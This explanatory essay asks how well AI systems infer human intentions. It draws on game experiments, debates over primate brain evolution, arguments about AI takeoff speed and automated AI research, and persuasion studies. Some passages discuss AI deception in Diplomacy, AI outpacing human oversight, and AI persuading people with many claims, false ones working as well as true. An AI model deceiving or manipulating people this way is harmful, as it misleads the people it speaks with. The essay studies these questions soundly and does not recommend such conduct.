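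Cicero needed this adjustment because people's statements can mislead a program that only imitates human players. For example, a player might thank the program for agreeing to withdraw when it had agreed to nothing. In records of human games, such messages usually followed a real agreement, so the program might withdraw.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. But Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games in 2024 and concluded that Cicero outplayed people mainly through strategy, and still had limited ability to persuade and deceive them.

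A poker player wants her opponents to understand as little as possible, while a Diplomacy player needs her allies to understand some of her plans. Business and politics are usually more like Diplomacy, so an AI working in them could rely partly on what people tell it, but would have to judge when they had a reason to mislead it.

### Winning without understanding

As the inspection game showed, a language model can raise its score without predicting its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured scores and predictions separately in hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies. Each match had 50 rounds. The winner of each round gained one point and the loser lost one, so a player who chose at random would average zero.

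Most of the opponents were programs. The simplest had a fixed bias or followed a rule, such as repeating a move after a win and switching after a loss. Others learned the model's habits, and the most sophisticated also accounted for the model learning about them. Xie and colleagues could look up each program's beliefs and the exact probability of its next move, and compare both with the models' predictions.

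Larger models didn't reliably win more. Against a program that accounted for the model's learning, two versions of Qwen2.5 did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The version with 3 billion parameters lost about 5 points a match as seeker and 11 as hider, while the version with 72 billion lost about 13 and 16.

Another model, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, scored very differently depending on its opponent:

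| Opponent | Points per match as seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Allows for the model's learning | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Training on good moves also improved a small Qwen model's scores, but its forecasts of the opponent's next move remained poor, less accurate than always answering 50%. A player can win with bad forecasts because the best move depends only on which side is more likely. If the true chance of heads is 55%, a forecast of 95% leads to the same move as a forecast of 55%.

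The researchers then trained the small model to forecast directly. It became quite accurate when they told it what kind of program it was facing and the program's settings. When they withheld this information, its average squared error rose more than fourfold, from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained it further with the information missing from half the examples. This made its error without the information about a third lower than the same amount of training on complete examples did, but its forecasts for the simplest learning program got worse.

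GPT-5.4 was also much worse at inferring an opponent's beliefs than at using them once they were supplied. Given the opponent's rules, it could nearly always work out the probability of the next move. Without them, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were worse than always answering 50%. When it was given the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best move on 96% of decisions, up from 67%.

This may be partly because there was too little evidence. The recorded histories in these tests had only ten rounds, and several kinds of opponent could have produced the same moves. But a smaller model with special training made better forecasts from the same histories, so GPT-5.4 did not use all the evidence it had. The test that supplied true beliefs covered only 54 decisions, and stronger models than GPT-5.4 now exist. The results also come from a single game with two moves, against programs whose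 beliefs may not resemble a person's.

### Fixed and improving targets

Inferring what people intend should become easier over time, at least when those people are unaided, because AI systems improve from year to year while human abilities change slowly. If a woman usually thinks two steps ahead in a guessing game, an AI can beat her by recognizing this and thinking exactly three steps ahead. Later AIs will be able to do the same and will have more records of how people behave.

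If two equally capable AIs improve at the same rate, neither may get better at predicting the other. Suppose that simulating an agent's decision takes as much computation as making it. An AI with 100 times a person's computing power could simulate her with 100 different combinations of goals and beliefs in the time she took to decide. Against an equal AI, it could run only one simulation and would have no computing power left to plan its own move. This would still be true if both AIs became ten times faster. There are probably shortcuts that make prediction take less computation, but a rival could use them too.

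People's abilities stay roughly fixed, but they can change their behaviour in response to being predicted. Job applicants who learn how a program screens CVs will rewrite theirs, which makes the program's old data less useful. People can also make themselves harder to predict by tossing a coin to decide, saying nothing, or taking advice from an AI. A negotiator who follows an AI's advice about when to bluff may be as hard to read as the AI. A modestly superhuman AI would therefore have its largest advantage over people who don't know it is watching or have no comparable help.

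AIs may also have ways to understand each other that people lack. Two AIs that wanted to cooperate could show each other their programs or the records of their reasoning, though each would have to check that the program it saw was the one running. Copies of the same model would also share many habits. When their interests conflict, an AI that reads its rival's program may end up back in the endless simulation, since the rival may be reading its program too. An arms race between such AIs, like the one that some biologists think drove the evolution of primate intelligence, could make each of them much better at reading people without making it any better at reading its rivals.

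## Does human evolution show that social cognition is hard?

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's and uses a lot of energy. Such an organ usually persists only if it brings some benefit. Many biologists think the benefit was social, because people who understood one another could cooperate, compete and deceive more successfully. One could argue from this that understanding other minds takes a great deal of computation, and that an AI will therefore find it hard too.

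Biologists still disagree about whether social life is the reason brains grew. Even if it is, social cognition may be easy to build into an AI despite having been hard to evolve.

### The social brain hypothesis

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noted that apes can solve much harder problems in a laboratory than they seem to face when looking for food. He suggested that they need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another. Another ape is harder to predict than a fruit tree because it may change its plans when approached.

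Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). They had collected reports of primates deceiving one another. In one, a young baboon saw an adult female dig up a root and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. He may only have learned that screaming gets rid of other baboons, without any idea of what his mother believed. But if such tricks work, animals that can see through them or have better ones are at an advantage.

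The anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested the hypothesis by comparing species. He found that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its complex processing, tend to live in larger groups. If humans follow the same pattern, their natural group size should be about 150, according to *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*. People and monkeys with more social contacts also tend to have larger brain areas for managing relationships.

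These correlations don't show whether large groups favoured larger brains or larger brains made large groups possible. They also don't show what the extra brain tissue was used for. An animal in a large group has to remember who is related to whom and who won the last fight, but that doesn't necessarily require inferring what the others intend.

### Diet, territory and company

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. The researchers considered diet, group size, social system and mating system (World Economic Forum, *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet*, 2017). After they allowed for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size and the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains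 than leaf-eaters. Fruit is harder to find than leaves but provides more energy, so eating it could have created the need for a larger brain or only supplied the energy for one. Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz prefer the second explanation, in which social life creates the need for a large brain and a better diet supplies the energy.

Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, repeated the comparison with two large datasets on primate behaviour. Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other. Adding group size, diet, the size of a species' range, whether it is active by day and whether it lives on the ground raised these figures only to 80% and 75%. All seven of the best statistical models included range size, while only two included group size. Group size mattered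 more when the researchers restricted the analysis to an older, smaller set of species, on which much of the earlier evidence for the social brain hypothesis depends.

However, the two collections gave different results even when they covered the same species. Behaviour is hard to reduce to a single number per species. In one population of yellow baboons, for example, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Powell and colleagues therefore doubt that such correlations can reveal why brains evolved, and this doubt also applies to the evidence for diet.

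Research from the past two years hasn't settled the matter. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two populations of a small fish that lives in empty shells in Lake Tanganyika. Where the shells lay close together, each fish had about six neighbours within half a metre and interacted about seven times as often as fish with scattered shells. Fish of average weight had brains 17% larger in the crowded population, although both populations fed at similar rates. But the study covered only two places, which may differ in other ways. Fish brains can also grow in response to experience, so the difference may not have evolved.

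Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have large brains for invertebrates, but mostly live alone, and many eat their own kind. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen et al., 2026) compared 79 species. Those living on or near the seafloor, where there is more food and more variety, had larger brains than those in open water. Gregarious species did not have larger brains than solitary ones. This shows that a large brain can evolve without much social life, but it doesn't show that primate brains evolved that way. The paper also cites a recent meta-analysis, mostly of mammals and birds, that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition.

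Few of these studies measure the ability to understand others. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* did measure it, and found little difference between monkey species with relaxed societies and species with strict hierarchies. Social life probably contributed to the growth of primate brains, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak, and the evidence that the extra brain tissue was used to infer intentions is even weaker.

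### A model of the human brain's growth

Comparing living species can't say much about why one lineage's brain tripled. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, approached this question with a mathematical model of a woman's life. She divides her energy among her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, and skills bring in more energy, but brain tissue is expensive to maintain. The model works out how evolution would shape her growth, given the mix of challenges she faces. This mix gave the best match to real human brains and bodies:

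| Challenge | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Digging up roots | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | Hunting together | 30% |
| Against another person | Fighting over a carcass | 0% |
| With a partner against another pair | Driving rivals from a carcass | 10% |

With this mix, the model predicts an adult brain of about 1.28 kg, close to the actual 1.3 kg for women. Cooperation made brains smaller, because people could rely on a partner's skill instead of developing their own. Frequent competition didn't produce human-sized brains and bodies either. When everyone's brain grew, food became so hard to win that a woman did better if she put less energy into her brain and had children sooner. In some runs, brain size rose and fell in cycles or the arms race collapsed.

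McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains how the two kinds of challenge differ. Rivals can match any gain in skill, which limits what the gain is worth, but natural challenges, such as cracking nuts, don't get harder as people get better at them.

The 60% comes from this model and is not a measurement of the past. In the model, social skill helps only when it brings in energy, which leaves out advantages such as finding a better mate. McElreath points out that the model also leaves out culture, which González-Forero and Gardner think may explain why young people could keep gaining useful skills for so long. They describe their analysis as a starting point.

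A later model, presented by González-Forero (2024) in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species without natural selection directly favouring larger brains. In the model, brains evolved to be larger because their size was genetically correlated with egg-bearing follicles that mature late in development. If something like this happened, brain size is a poor guide to how much thinking any task required. The question is still open, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, propose settling it by testing how well rival models of this kind predict brain and body growth.

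### The cognitive niche

Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that intelligence, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable, so it may be a mistake to look for a separate social cause. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime and tell others about it, while the defenses of animals and plants, such as speed, shells and poisons, change only over many generations.

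Pinker gives the example of the Yanomamö, who live in the Amazon and hunt armadillos in their burrows. The hunters can tell that a burrow is active from the insects at its entrance. They fill it with smoke, block the other exits and listen for movement underground. On one hunt, they still couldn't find the animal. A man pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it, and the others dug where they heard the knot.

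The hunters in this armadillo hunt needed to know about animals, fire and sound, and to understand what the others were trying to do. Nobody can tell how much of their brainpower evolved for catching prey and how much for understanding one another. Such skills also take a long time to learn. Men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more calories than they produce until they are 18, and their production peaks at 32.

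### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

Giving people and apes the same tests is a more direct way to find out what is special about human minds. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people.

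Each participant spent between three and five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward when its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following a person's gaze, using a gesture to find a reward and copying the solution to a puzzle. These are the percentages of correct responses:

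| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues take the result as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from and with others. Children use these skills to learn what their group knows, including language and mathematics, and so become much better than apes at almost everything else. A child who grew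 up outside any culture would develop few of these abilities.

The task closest to inferring an intention required participants to work out what a person had tried and failed to do. Children were right 85% of the time, chimpanzees 59% and orangutans 56%. The children's lead was much larger in social learning. That was tested by a single task with three trials, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of their overall social lead over the chimpanzees. Without it, the overall lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The results are therefore better evidence that children are exceptional at copying than that they are exceptional at inferring intentions.

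The species may also differ more in physical cognition than their scores suggest. Participants could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing brings scores closer together. The children did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, and scored the same overall only because they were bad at using the stick (23%, compared with 74%). Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

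All the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no clear effect of testing apes with a human instead of another ape, and that the apes were bolder in the test setting than the children. They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, so at least some social skills, such as following a person's gestures, don't need a large brain.

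### Born or taught

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human brains can store more information and pass it faster between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that this general increase is enough to explain what sets human intelligence apart, without a special social skill. People also outperform other primates at remembering objects and sequences, which we wouldn't expect if the adaptation were purely social. Apes and monkeys have some ability in almost every social skill that researchers have proposed as uniquely human, but fall behind as the tasks become more complicated. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied the three-stage solution.

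The children's ordinary scores on Herrmann's physical tasks are hard to explain under this theory, unless those tasks required less information than the social ones. But if the theory is right, a moderate increase in general capacity can greatly improve social understanding. That possibility also matters for how suddenly AI might improve.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a different objection in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). By the age of two and a half, children have spent thousands of hours with people who talk to them and show them things, so a skill that appears by then may still be learned. Heyes argues that genes gave humans better general learning and more interest in other people, while culture supplied the rest. On this view, children learn to read minds much as they later learn to read print, with help from adults who already know how and from words like "think" and "want". Literate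 adults have a brain region that specialises in written words, even though writing is too recent for the region to have evolved for that purpose.

Research on deaf people in Nicaragua provides some evidence that children learn about beliefs through conversation. Deaf Nicaraguans began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, when schools first brought many of them together. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned an early form of it, with few signs for mental states, did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. The adults improved after they learned more of these signs. But Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found in 2005 that 15-month-old babies seemed surprised when someone acted against her own false belief, which is hard to explain if children need conversation to learn about beliefs. Other researchers, however, have had trouble repeating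 several results of this kind.

If Heyes is right, evolution selected for good general learning rather than for mind-reading specifically, and each child learns mind-reading from other people in a few years. An AI that learns from text has access to far more talk about what people think and want than any child hears, though it has no parent to correct it and can't see who is speaking.

### Are old skills the hard ones?

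In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at draughts but couldn't see or move around as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them extremely good at it, and people do it without noticing how much work it takes. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, and it seems difficult only because it takes conscious effort. People also infer intentions quickly and without noticing, so the same argument suggests that inferring intentions will be harder for machines than algebra.

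This pattern partly reflects which examples people remember. Long division and face recognition stand out because the first was easy for early computers and hard for people, while the second was the reverse. Plenty of tasks, such as forecasting the weather a month ahead, are hard for both, and others are easy for both. A list of surprising cases doesn't show that skills that evolved long ago are generally harder to build.

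Moravec's argument also made more sense when programmers had to write down the rules for each skill, because nobody can write down how they recognise a face. Modern systems learn from examples. They became good at recognising faces and speech long before robots could do much housework, although seeing and moving are both ancient skills. The supply of examples explains this better than how long ago each skill evolved, since the internet is full of pictures but has few records of how firmly to hold a wet plate.

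It is also unclear how old mind-reading is. Apes have some understanding of goals, so that part is probably many millions of years old. Herrmann and colleagues think the specifically human social skills probably hadn't yet appeared in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, which makes them very recent by Moravec's standards. His argument would then predict that goals are harder than beliefs for machines to infer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did do much worse on goals than on beliefs in the test about a person in a house, but most of that gap came from losing track of events, which has little to do with how old a skill is.

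### Tall trees

Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours do. If they all stayed short, each would get as much light while growing much less wood. A 40-metre trunk shows how strongly the trees competed, not how hard it is to reach sunlight. A bird can reach the same light by flying above the canopy.

Brains may have grown for the same reason. If two rivals both double their skill at outguessing each other, each still wins half their contests but has a larger brain that uses more energy. That energy use depends on how much the rival's brain grew, so we can't use it to estimate how much computation an outsider would need to understand either of them.

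People who evolved to infer one another's intentions may also have evolved to conceal their own, which would make those intentions harder for an AI to infer too. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, as we would expect if lying and lie detection had improved together. But any such defences evolved against human observers. Someone who can control her face for a minute has no inherited defence against an AI that compares what she is saying with everything she wrote last year, although she can notice what is happening and change her behaviour within days.

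Evolution does set an upper limit on the difficulty. The human brain handles social understanding as well as sight, movement, language and everything else people do, so human-level social understanding can't require more computation than a brain provides. This gives no lower limit, because a machine might use a more efficient method.

The social brain hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the view that extra computation barely helps. If the work doubles with every hidden yes-or-no variable, a brain with three times the computing power can handle fewer than two more variables. If understanding people were mainly a search of this kind, larger brains would hardly have improved it, and natural selection would have been unlikely to favor them for that purpose. So if social life did make the brain triple in size, that is some reason to expect that greater capacity makes people easier to understand.

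This argument may not hold under competition, because a small advantage over a rival can bring large benefits. A woman who can consider one more possibility than her neighbour may win most of their disputes, even if she understands people only slightly better. The human brain could therefore have tripled in size for a small improvement in social understanding. But an AI with an equally small lead over people could also win disproportionately often.

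## What follows for the speed of AI takeoff?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, a short time for evolution. Humans have since flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees still use sticks and stones as tools. People who expect a sudden takeoff often cite this history as evidence that a small change to a mind can make it far more capable. But if the change that set humans apart was mainly social, it may have no equivalent in AI.

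Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary economic standards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

Four arguments connect takeoff speed with social skill:

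| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Small changes to the brain made humans far more capable than chimpanzees. AI developers may find similar changes. | AI may improve suddenly. |
| Culture | Humans pulled ahead mainly by learning from one another. AI learns from human culture from the start. | The human example is weak evidence for a sudden jump. |
| Social lag | Understanding people is hard for AI. Changing the world means persuading, managing and negotiating with them. | AI will affect the world more slowly than its technical skill suggests. |
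| Lighter load | Much of the human brain serves social life. Technical work doesn't need that part. | AI can reach expert technical skill with less computation than a brain uses, so takeoff is faster. |

The argument from small changes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. Christiano and the philosopher Magnus Vinding have made versions of the argument from culture. The arguments from social lag and a lighter load have no well-known advocate in this form.

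### A few million years

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so whatever separates human brains from chimpanzee brains can't be very complicated. Yet human brains, which evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, can also design nuclear reactors. He concludes that some small changes improve a mind at a great many tasks at once, and that AI developers may come across one. He also denies that a mind with most of the right parts will achieve most of the results, since chimpanzees have nearly everything a human brain has but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

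Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so simple improvements in these skills could go unmade for a long time. A company that has never tried to make its vans watertight can probably do it with a few rubber seals, while a boatbuilder has already made the easy improvements. AI developers are like the boatbuilder, because they are always trying to make their systems more useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily.

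*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes this reply at length, gives it only moderate support. Its author gives about a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. Researchers have missed such improvements before. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a training process rather than design a modern AI's abilities one by one, so they may get abilities they didn't plan or fail to get ones they wanted.

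A response to that essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, points out that simple changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved. The important question is whether AI developers would overlook similar changes. Human evolution is weak evidence on this, because developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and have the human mind to imitate.

### What AI already gets from human culture

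The cultural intelligence hypothesis gives another reason to doubt the analogy. An ape that is good at learning from others gains little if the others know hardly anything, and knowledge can't build up in a group whose members are bad at learning it. Once human ancestors had some of both, each made the other more valuable, and progress sped up. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong argues that AI won't go through this change, because language models have had most of human culture to learn from since the beginning, and developers have always rewarded them for using it.

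Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people do today, but no culture that could teach it to them. The great leap in knowledge and technology therefore came between early and modern humans, long after the split from chimpanzees. He adds that going from no science to some science can happen only once. Later discoveries improve on what people already know, so he expects them to make less difference.

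He also doubts that human abilities occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible abilities. In chess, the best human rating is about 2,500 points above a beginner's, while estimates put perfect play only about 700 points higher. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. Chess may be a poor guide to other skills, though, because no one can improve on perfect play, while a company can keep gaining from better engineering or a better understanding of its customers.

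The argument from culture depends on a disputed account of human evolution. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that a general increase in the brain's capacity explains human intelligence, Yudkowsky's analogy recovers some of its force.

Even if social learning was the main cause, it may have brought sudden gains. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes experiments suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more reliable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong, compared with about 20 at 95%. Similarly, an AI that makes a fatal mistake on 10% of steps gets through about 10 steps of a long project on average, and halving its error rate doubles that. A small improvement in reliability could therefore suddenly make some long projects feasible.

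AIs could also develop something like a culture of their own. A person who learns a trade has to teach it to each apprentice, while a developer can make a million copies of a model that has learned it. Vinding's claim that the human leap can't happen twice doesn't rule out a different leap driven by AI culture. So the argument from culture removes much of the evidence for a sudden takeoff but provides little evidence for a gradual one.

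### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) depends less on the comparison with chimpanzees. He doesn't expect language models ever to found and run a billion-dollar company without help. He thinks researchers will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain, which will go from seeming unimportant to far surpassing people within two years, or perhaps almost at once. His rough guess is that this AI is 5 to 25 years away.

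Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a single learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The same genome builds the cortex in experts of every field, and people learn to fly aircraft or write software without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't yet found. He estimates that an AI built around it would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. He also thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models.

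He expects so little further work because a brain-like AI would learn differently from a language model. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but then have trouble getting far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting it to human level would be the hard part, and the same method would then improve it further.

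One objection to Byrnes's view is that someone should already have found such a powerful method, given how much money it would make. He accepts that overlooked breakthroughs are rare but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. Another objection is that developers would use an AI's easy advantages, such as speed and copying, to make up for its weaknesses before it reached the human level, so progress would look gradual. Byrnes replies that something would then have to hold the AI back for years just below superintelligence, and he can't see what it would be.

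Byrnes rejects the idea that language models will reach superintelligence first or discover the new method themselves. He compares them to other research tools, such as programming software and search engines. AI companies' recent reports of models doing days of research work make that comparison less convincing than it was in 2025, but they don't show that language models can do research without people.

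His scenario depends little on how hard it is to understand people. He expects the AI to learn whatever it lacks, for instance by reading about an unfamiliar subject for a day, which might be months or years of thinking at its speed. But it couldn't learn what a particular supplier intends by reading about negotiation. It would have to ask, or wait to see what the supplier did, and people respond at human speed. So even after a very sudden technical takeoff, an AI could know much less about particular people than about physics, although it could talk to many people at once.

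### Automating AI research

If AI research requires little understanding of people, an AI's social weakness won't slow the research down much. A researcher who wants a model to train faster can try a change and measure the result without having to infer anyone's intentions.

Anthropic and OpenAI report fast progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its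 own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on limited pieces of the work. It also warns that the amount of work OpenAI gives agents doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. All these figures come from companies measuring their own products.

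The definition of a research intern may also leave out some of the need to understand people. When a task is well defined, someone has already worked out what the team wants. A researcher who hears "make the model more helpful" has to find out what her colleagues mean, which of them disagree and what users would accept. If agents often needed help because they misunderstood such requests, social skill would matter for research. The published figures don't separate these cases from ordinary technical mistakes.

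### When would the improvements feed themselves?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's help with research would make progress accelerate without any more staff or chips. In their basic model, this happens when

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the pace of research changes when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving out any help from AI. The same gain in efficiency raises AI's capability by c percent, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up research by b percent. Progress speeds up only if a + b × c is above 1, because each further 1% is a bigger improvement as algorithms get better. If a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If b × c rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

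In ordinary industries, *a* alone is well below 1 because the easy discoveries come first. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to add, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to measure its capability. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive with a 9% gain per point, compared with 4 times at 15%.

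These estimates suggest that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but the gain per point seems to be rising. The numbers are also very uncertain. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, called the paper's calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The model has no separate term for understanding people. Most of the obstacles it includes are technical or economic, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. The paper cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Human researchers could still slow AI progress if AI lacked their judgement about what to try, but that judgement is mostly about ideas rather than people.

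Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by just under half, and the other part then limits any further gain. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, because adding agents leads to more waste and repetition. Some of that repetition may happen because agents don't know what the others are trying to do. Shared plans and records should help more with this than a better theory of mind.

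Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities that help with AI research and broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones improve slowly, and social skill is probably mostly a broad capability. If so, AI could advance very quickly inside laboratories while most workplaces change much more slowly.

Slow change outside AI research could still slow the research later. In a fuller version of the model, AI increases income, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI. An AI that couldn't deal with customers or colleagues would earn less, leaving less money for chips. This would matter less if AI could earn enough from programming and other technical work.

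### Persuading people without understanding them well

Persuasion seems to be the sort of task on which a socially weak AI should struggle. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The shifts in this table are in percentage points, compared with people who had talked to an AI about something non-political:

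| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best volunteers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. These AIs therefore already meet the standard for modestly superhuman in short political conversations by text.

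In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the 13 groups they compared, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

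A persuader who can make 37 points doesn't need to know which of them will matter to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for why making many claims can persuade people, although the total number might also impress them or each claim might add a little. If the first explanation is right, AI can partly replace inferring what matters to a listener with making more points.

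Tailoring arguments to the listener adds surprisingly little to their persuasiveness. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point. Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), where GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents in debates only when it had basic facts about the other person, such as their age and politics. But their study had only 900 participants, and such facts reveal little about what someone is thinking during a conversation.

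The effects also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the effect of talking to AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Managing and negotiating

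Getting a stranger to shift their opinion by a few points on a rating scale is easier than getting a company to sign a contract. Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to talk, had little at stake and didn't know the persuader. An employee with a friend in a company's finance department may find out why the department rejects every proposal, while an AI that has never met anyone there can only send more arguments.

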